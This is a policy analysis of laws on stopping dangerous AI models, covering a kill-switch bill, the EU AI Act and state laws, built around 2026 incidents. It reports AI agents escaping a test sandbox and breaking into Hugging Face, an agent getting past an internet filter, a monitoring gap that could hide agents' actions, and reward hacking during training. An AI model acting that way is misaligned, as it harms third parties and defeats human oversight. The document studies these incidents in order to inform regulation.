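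The department might not have to wait long, because only the second kind of incident involves deaths or damage. If a system hid a single action from its monitoring software or changed its own safety restrictions without permission, that would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. If a dangerous model tends to misbehave in small ways first, the Secretary could order a stop before a disaster.

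There may be no such warning when a model follows a criminal's instructions. The developer could argue that the user pursued the bad goal and the model only did as it was told. If that argument succeeded, the Secretary would have to wait for ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The government could answer that a model working for an attacker is pursuing a goal its developer never intended. That reading of the definition is possible, but it would make every successful bypass of a safeguard a loss of control, which seems far broader than the sponsors intended.

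That uncertainty matters for the Fable 5 case. The bill's sponsors complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models, and claimed that their bill addresses the problem. But the models had not hidden anything or resisted a shutdown, and researchers had found the bypass by testing, which the bill excludes. The Secretary of Homeland Security therefore probably could not have stopped Fable 5 under this bill. If Anthropic was right that the bypass was minor, it would have been better not to stop the model.

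### Whether an escape from a test counts

An incident is covered only if it takes place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. The exclusion is meant to let a developer test whether its model resists a shutdown without facing an emergency order if the model does so during the test.

But the incident that prompted the bill began in a test. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal evaluation had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that the whole incident was part of structured testing, because it had asked the models to attempt advanced attacks to measure their abilities, and the evaluation was still running when they left their test environment. If that argument held, the Secretary could not have issued an order. OpenAI would also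 not have had to report the incident within 15 days, because the reporting duty uses the same definition.

The opposite reading relies on the bill's definition of red-teaming, which requires "a controlled environment". On this reading, a model operating on another company's servers is no longer in a controlled environment, so what it does there is not part of the test. OpenAI would reply that the requirement applies only to red-teaming, and that the bill does not define "other structured testing". The government could answer that nobody can structure a test on computers whose owner has not agreed to it.

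The second reading fits the bill's purpose better. Lieu's office named the Hugging Face attack as one of the problems the bill addresses, and Lieu again used the escape as his main example in *AI is already too powerful* (2026). A court might still follow the bill's plain words rather than its sponsors' intentions. Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a system acts on a computer outside the test.

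One of the models involved was also unreleased. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill as covering systems that a company offers to third parties, which would exclude such a model. The bill's text can also be read more broadly, because it defines a covered system only by the cost of the computing power, and the condition of offering such a system to others applies to the company. OpenAI already sells several such systems, so the bill could also cover an expensive unreleased model.

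### Objections and replies

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, doubts that the government could use the power in time. He told Reason, in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, that it is "very unlikely" to solve a cyber intrusion immediately. This is a fair criticism of the emergency orders, because the Secretary would first have to hear of the incident, which a company could take 15 days to report, and then consult two other officials. It applies less to the duty to be able to stop a model, since a company with a tested shutdown procedure could use it within minutes without waiting for a government order.

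Thierer thinks officials are more likely to misuse the power than to use it well, and warns that a kill switch over a communications technology endangers free speech. Reason compares the bill to a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which failed partly because of free speech concerns. A government might want to silence a chatbot that criticises it. The bill's list of incidents makes such an order harder to defend, but the phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" is loose, and the model would stay offline while the company disputed whether the phrase applied.

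The sponsors can reply that the government already has a broader power, since the Commerce Department needed no incident to act against Anthropic. Lieu wants the government to have "the clear authority and process" to shut down dangerous models. This reply would be more convincing if the bill prevented the department from using export controls in the same way again. The bill does not limit those powers, so an administration that could not show a covered incident could still send another letter like Lutnick's.

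Thierer also fears that companies will meet the legal minimum instead of competing to be safer, which he calls a "false baseline of safety", and that American developers will be at a disadvantage against Chinese ones, whom American law does not govern. The bill's definition has no nationality test, so on its face it covers foreign companies, but an order would be difficult to enforce against a company with no American assets. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, by contrast expects developers that can stop their agents to win customers in riskier markets, and compares shutdown controls to a car's brakes. Neither side offers much evidence. Anthropic's quick shutdown on 12 June suggests that, as with SB 1047, the burden would be small for a company that runs its models on its own servers.

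### The bill's prospects

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise, the bill lapses and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Lieu and Moran will be in a stronger position in the next Congress. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post in the House. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moran will co-chair a new cross-party caucus on AI safety. President Trump could still veto the bill.

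### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could also weaken the existing rules by overriding (pre-empting) SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but it has refused to do so several times. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 lawmakers kept a similar clause out of the annual defence bill, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the other means the administration then tried.

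| Date | Attempt | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in a budget bill | Removed by the Senate |
| December 2025 | Clause in the defence bill | Left out |
| December 2025 | Executive order creating a task force to sue states and withholding some broadband funds | No court ruling that overrides a state AI law |
| March 2026 | White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Not enacted |
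| June 2026 | House draft with a three-year override | Developed into the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules | Proposed, with public comments submitted |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In committee, under revision |

Neither an executive order nor a policy statement can repeal a state law, but the FRONTIER Act could override one. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting.

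A state duty to shut down a dangerous model fits none of those areas well. California could therefore argue that the emergency shutdown power proposed by Governor Newsom's panel would survive, while a new 48-hour reporting deadline would not. The AI Kill Switch Act does not override state safety laws, though it shields the information that companies submit from state open-records laws.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make the FRONTIER Act a federal minimum, so states could keep laws that protect people better. Obernolte has not agreed to the change, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a bill that barred states from exceeding federal standards.

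Companies want one set of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the technology industry group CCIA, argued at a debate on 1 December that conflicting state laws burden small businesses most and could drive some services out of certain states. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and let states handle matters such as deepfakes and fraud.

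Fiefia's division makes sense for a shutdown order, since a model that runs on servers in several states is easier for one national authority to stop. But removing the states' powers first would be risky, because as of early December Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law and the revised text of the FRONTIER Act had not appeared.

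## Where several actors can stop a model and where none must

The table shows who must stop a dangerous model, and who may order a stop, at each stage from training to the publication of its weights.

| Stage | AI Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Nobody must stop, and the Commission has no clear power to order it | Developer, only if its own protocol required it; a court could enforce this | Developer, only if its framework promises it; no office can order it | As SB 53, but an unregistered developer may not train at all |
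| Internal use | Nobody clearly must, and the Commission's power is doubtful | Developer, except for testing; a court could order it | As for training | As for training |
| Hosted service | Provider, at most by implication; the Commission may request a restriction, withdrawal or recall | Developer, unless it made the model safe enough; a court could order it | As for training | As for training |
| Another firm's product | From December 2027 or August 2028, the provider, distributor and deployer of a high-risk system; a national authority must act on a breach | Developer must stop supplying the model, but the product's maker has no duty | Developer, only if its framework promises to cut off supply | As SB 53 |
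| Released weights | The Commission may end the provider's own supply; nobody must stop all downloaded copies | Developer must not publish dangerous weights; nobody must stop copies held by others | Developer, only if its framework promises not to publish; nobody must stop copies | As SB 53 |

The AI Act's duties are strongest for finished products and weakest for the developer's internal use of a model. SB 1047, by contrast, would have restricted the developer's own use of a dangerous model but placed no duty on a bank or a software firm. Under the two enacted state laws, the only duty to stop a model at any stage is one the developer has written for itself.

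High-risk AI in cars, aircraft and trains is an exception in the AI Act's product row, because Article 2(2) exempts it from most of the Act, including the articles on withdrawal. The Act relies instead on AI requirements being added to the laws for each type of vehicle, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. Agents running on these models left their sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

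Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. It reported that AI agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and it alerted the authorities before anyone had identified the agents as OpenAI's, according to IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. Officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* said OpenAI told the European Commission before it told the public on 21 July.

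OpenAI could have acted much earlier. An internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, and the evaluation continued after an alert in June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

The deadlines in the next table run from 20 July. The entries for the two laws that were not in force describe what would have happened if those laws had applied.

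| Law | Did it cover the attack? | Report due | Duty to end the test | Who could order an end to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Lawyers disagree | Without undue delay; 25 July under the Code of Practice | None | Probably nobody |
| SB 1047 | Probably, if the models met its thresholds | 23 July | Only under OpenAI's own protocol | A court, if OpenAI had violated the law |
| SB 53 | OpenAI yes, the attack probably not | 4 August, if reportable | Only under OpenAI's own framework | Nobody under the Act |
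| RAISE Act | As SB 53 | 23 July, if reportable | Only under OpenAI's own framework | Nobody under the Act |

The disagreement about the AI Act concerns its exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, thinks this exemption probably puts the attack outside the reporting rules. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), conclude that OpenAI did have to report the attack, but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

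OpenAI's reporting duties may differ for the two models. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI had reporting duties for it under Article 55, whatever the status of the unreleased model. But according to The Next Web, the unreleased model did most of the work, so the duties may have covered only the model that contributed less.

It is also uncertain whether the attack counts as a serious incident under the Act, because stolen credentials at a software platform fit the definition only loosely. The Code of Practice is clearer, giving signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a cybersecurity breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI's early briefing came well within that limit.

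Even if the Act applied in full, OpenAI could have reported the attack and carried on testing. The Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August, and they concern the market. If the Commission had made OpenAI withdraw Sol from sale in Europe, OpenAI could still have continued the test in its own facilities.

SB 1047 would have set a firmer deadline but would probably not have ended the test either. Its ban on dangerous use exempted genuine evaluations, and nothing published suggests damage close to the $500 million at which a cyberattack counted as critical harm. Its reporting duty might have been more useful. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, starting when they had enough facts to reasonably believe one had occurred. If the escapes in late May had clearly raised the risk of critical harm, California's attorney general would have heard of them about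 six weeks before the attack.

Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so OpenAI probably had nothing to report under SB 53 unless the agents had deceived the company in a way the Act makes reportable. California's attorney general did not sue until November, four months after OpenAI itself identified the agents.

### The pauses that followed

After the attack, OpenAI stopped several kinds of work without an order from any authority. In August it paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the pause affected the training that prepares OpenAI's latest models for release. The company held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

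A second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with access to tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

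On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests. SB 1047 would have required such a decision if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. Under the laws in force, OpenAI could probably have released the model after publishing the required documents, unless its own framework ruled that out.

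Anthropic made similar choices after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July that three of its models had also broken into outside organisations. It then halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

These pauses show that a developer will sometimes give up a release or weeks of training when no law requires it. They are weaker evidence that developers stop in time. OpenAI first paused after a public scandal, although its staff had seen the warning signs two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several of them.

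### Unreleased models

The widest gap in these laws concerns unreleased models, such as OpenAI's research model. No law now in force clearly requires a developer to stop training or testing one, even after the model has attacked another company.

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot assume the AI Act doesn't apply to models they keep in-house. The Act gives this argument some support. Under Article 3, supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union" can count as putting it into service, which might cover an agent that a developer's staff use in Dublin. Recital 97 exempts a model used for internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a commercial chatbot would arguably not be exempt.

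OpenAI could rely on a different exemption, Article 2(6), which excludes models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". OpenAI has described the model mainly responsible as an internal research model, according to The Next Web. The word "sole" weakens this defence if OpenAI also uses the model to improve its products.

Article 76 of the AI Act lets a national authority suspend or end testing in real-world conditions after a serious incident. This power covers planned trials, such as testing a hiring tool on real applicants before its launch. OpenAI meant its test to stay in a sealed environment, so there was no such trial to suspend.

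Developers find out whether a model can attack a hospital by asking it to try, and a duty to stop after every alarming result would be hardest on those that test most thoroughly. That is a good reason to be careful about banning tests, but it no longer applies once the agents are on a third party's servers. A law could require the developer to end the test at that point without restricting closed tests.

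### Copied weights and cloud companies

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can stop every copy, and not everyone who runs a copy has a duty under the AI Act to stop it. Article 2(10) exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from deployers' duties. Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under the Act's bans or are subject to transparency duties. A hobbyist running a downloaded model at home therefore has no duty under the Act to stop it, although criminal law still forbids using it to attack a hospital.

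The decision to publish a model is therefore the last one that affects all copies of it. The ban in SB 1047 was aimed at that decision. The Commission can probably block a first release in the EU if it learns of the danger beforehand. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require only disclosure.

Cloud companies could stop some of the copies that developers cannot reach, but the AI Act gives them a role only in certain cases. It defines importers and distributors as companies that supply an AI system and has no equivalent category for those that supply another company's model. A cloud marketplace that sells a finished hiring tool is therefore a distributor and must hold back a non-conforming tool once that duty applies. A cloud company that only rents out machines on which customers run a downloaded model has no such duty.

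Hugging Face is in a similar position as a host. It could remove a dangerous model's download page within minutes, but none of the four laws clearly requires it to. The AI Act leaves in place the EU's separate rules for online intermediaries, under which a host can be liable if it knows of illegal content and does not act quickly. It is doubtful that a set of weights is illegal content merely because someone could misuse it.

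Leaving hosts out protects customers as well. A cloud company can't easily judge whether a customer's model is dangerous, and if it faced penalties for guessing wrong, it might cut off harmless customers to be safe. A narrower duty, such as switching off a copy when its developer reports that it has escaped, would avoid much of this problem, but none of the laws contains one.

### Reports to offices that cannot order a stop

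In California and New York, incident reports go to offices that cannot order anyone to stop a model, so even a report that arrives within three days could have no effect unless the developer acts.

In the EU, reports about models go to the AI Office, which acts for the Commission and can ask for a recall. It is hard to know when a developer must report. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's posted their results on DseWiki, a German website for developers. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, and some of the agents also tried to exploit the site's security flaws, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

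OpenAI filed an incident report about the website, but The Next Web notes that nobody has explained which duty the report was meant to fulfil. The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so it is unclear whether any deadline applied. OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident, known as RubyGems. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesman said the AI Office knew of that incident and was in contact with the company. The article adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

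According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a reporting template and said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This removes one reason not to report, but developers still have to judge which incidents are serious.

Reports about some high-risk systems may also go to the wrong country. A developer that built both the model and the system will report to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the national authority where the developer or its legal representative is based. For example, if an American developer's hiring tool discriminates against applicants in Germany and the developer's representative is in Ireland, Article 75(1a) requires the AI Office to inform the Irish authority. The German authority may have to rely on notices from the employers using the tool, whom it supervises.

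### Who may restart a model

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, it blocked internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. These attempts revealed previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed.

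That was a serious test, but OpenAI designed it and decided that the results were good enough. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, reported several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of the company's monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

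No law required OpenAI to wait for that verification, and the public learned of the restart three weeks later. The laws have detailed rules on reporting an incident but almost none on when a model may run again:

- In the AI Act, a deployer that suspends a high-risk system does not need anyone's permission to resume using it. A provider must correct a non-conforming system before it puts the system back on sale, but in most cases it first judges for itself whether the correction worked.
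- Article 93 has no procedure for lifting a Commission request to restrict or recall a model.
- SB 1047 had no separate rule on restarting. Its ban would still have applied to any renewed use or release, so a developer would have had to reduce the danger first.
- SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no rule at all, unless the developer's own framework contains one.

Article 75b of the AI Act comes closest to a procedure for restarting a stopped system. It applies only to AI systems that the AI Office supervises. A company that has made a binding commitment to keep a system switched off can ask the Office to reopen the case if the facts have materially changed, for example because the company has repaired the system. The Office "may" agree, but the article sets no deadline for its answer.

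A rule on restarting could make developers slower to pause. If OpenAI had needed the Commission's approval to resume, it might have risked another escape rather than start a pause it could not end on its own. A milder rule, such as a duty to publish the evidence for a restart a week beforehand, would deter developers less. Outside evaluators could then object while the model was still off.

### A national authority and the Commission

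In the recruitment example, the German authority may be investigating the hiring tool in 2028 while the Commission examines the model underneath it. If the tool is a general-purpose system that employers can use directly for a high-risk purpose, Article 75(2) requires the German authority to cooperate with the AI Office when evaluating the tool. The AI Office must share relevant information about the model that the authority cannot get otherwise. Article 74(11) also allows joint investigations of some high-risk systems that present a serious risk in several countries.

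Under these rules, the German authority can order the software firm to withdraw the tool without waiting for the Commission's findings, and the Commission can act on the model without asking Germany. Their decisions would rarely conflict, because one concerns the tool and the other the model.

The main danger is that the German authority and the Commission each wait for the other to act. A German official may reasonably think that the fault lies in the model and ask the Commission to act under Article 88(2), but that article sets no deadline for the Commission to answer. The Commission, in turn, may see a discriminatory hiring tool as a matter for Germany. Meanwhile, the German authority must still act on any breach it has found in the tool, although it could delay the finding by keeping its evaluation open.

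Under the Act, the AI Office alone supervises a developer that builds a tool on its own model, so the office decides whether to stop that tool. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the office and the national authorities as working together, which is true of how they exchange information but not of this decision.

### Companies that can wait for each other

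The bank, the software firm and the model's developer can also each wait for another to act. From December 2027 the AI Act gives the bank and the software firm independent duties, so neither can legally justify a delay by citing the other's role. But the Act does not rank the companies, and each judges its own evidence.

The bank might think that one odd shortlist proves little and that the software firm would know if the tool were faulty. The firm might think that the developer will correct the new version of its model. The developer may not have heard of either concern.

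The firm can complain to the Commission about the developer, but only under its own name. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), it must explain why it qualifies as a company that builds on the model, set out a reasoned case and email a signed form. A small firm may hesitate to complain about a supplier it cannot easily replace. The bank cannot use this channel unless it has built its own system on the model, and the AI Office's general complaints tool excludes breaches of the rules for model providers. The bank can still write to the AI Office informally or tell the German authority.

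In California and New York no rule divides responsibility among these companies, because only the developer has duties.

The Hugging Face attack shows how this can happen even when the companies have no contract with each other. Hugging Face knew about the attack but could not switch off agents belonging to an unknown company. OpenAI could switch them off but took until 20 July to conclude that they were its own. A duty to stop would not have solved this problem unless OpenAI had recognised its agents sooner.

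### Orders from two jurisdictions

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can receive orders about it from several governments at once. Suppose the Commission asks a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, and the US Commerce Department sends the developer an export-control order like the one it sent Anthropic in June 2026. The developer can comply with both by switching the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did after the June order.

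The four laws contain no rule for deciding whose order comes first. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and the member states exchange confidential information with foreign authorities with which they have confidentiality arrangements. Such exchanges could help two authorities agree on the danger, but the article does not require either to wait for the other or recognise its order.

Restarting a model is harder than stopping it, because both authorities must lift their orders before the developer can serve everyone again. The slower authority therefore determines how long some customers go without the model. One authority might accept a new filter on dangerous requests, while the other wants the developer to retrain the model.

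Two governments can also make conflicting demands of a developer. The Commission may demand access to a model's weights for testing. Under an American order like the one in June, giving the Commission's European experts that access could require an export licence. If the licence did not arrive in time, the developer might have to choose between a European fine and criminal charges in the United States. The Commission could avoid the conflict by extending its deadline, but the AI Act does not require it to.

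### Where the decision should lie

Supporters of leaving the decision to developers can argue that developers act faster and know more about their systems than authorities do. OpenAI moved to contain its agents on the day it identified them, which no authority could have done from outside. It also had the logs of the test and knew which machines to switch off. A Commission official similarly told reporters in July that the incidents showed "the importance of really putting in place the necessary monitoring activities by the developers", according to The Indian Express.

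The developer's advantage in knowledge is smaller than it looks. Küsters argues that reading a model's written reasoning, a central hope for supervising AI, offers little practical protection at scale. Someone studying a single run may spot misbehaviour, but a company won't necessarily get a usable alarm from millions of runs. OpenAI's own account partly supports him, since its staff noticed some escapes but the evaluation continued. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's training had also sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. A developer with that problem may be slow to see the resulting behaviour as a reason to stop.

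The best argument for letting authorities decide is that they don't lose revenue when a model goes offline. The threat of an order may also influence companies more than the threat of a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that an order to stop using a system until its compliance can be proven could hurt more than a one-time penalty. He expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year of enforcement.

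But authorities have other reasons to hesitate, such as a lack of staff or fear of a trade dispute. An official who wrongly stops a popular model will also face immediate criticism, while the harm from leaving a dangerous one running may never become public. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe's response to the Hugging Face attack "has been silence", as Soares reports. The complaint was a little unfair in July, because the Commission could not yet use its enforcement powers. By early December, it had held those powers for four months without publicly restricting any model.

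Neither side's case supports letting one actor decide alone. Sharing the decision can be a safeguard, because a second actor may notice what the first missed or did not want to see. Hugging Face raised the alarm before OpenAI had identified its agents, and Anthropic found its own breaches after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. If only the developer could raise an alarm or stop a model, no one else could correct its mistakes.

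When several actors may stop a model but none has to act first, each has a reason to wait. Christoph thinks that early structured dialogues under the AI Act could produce meaningful commitments without years of litigation, but warns that if they end in vague assurances, providers will conclude that the AI Office is reluctant to confront them. A developer could also use a long dialogue to keep a model on sale.

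A law can reduce the waiting by naming who must act first and setting a deadline after which someone else takes over. Article 79 does this for AI systems by giving the company at most 15 working days to obey an order before the national authority must step in. The proposal from Governor Newsom's panel follows the same sequence for emergencies. For a model that can attack another company within minutes, the deadline would have to be far shorter, and an official would have to be on duty when it expired.
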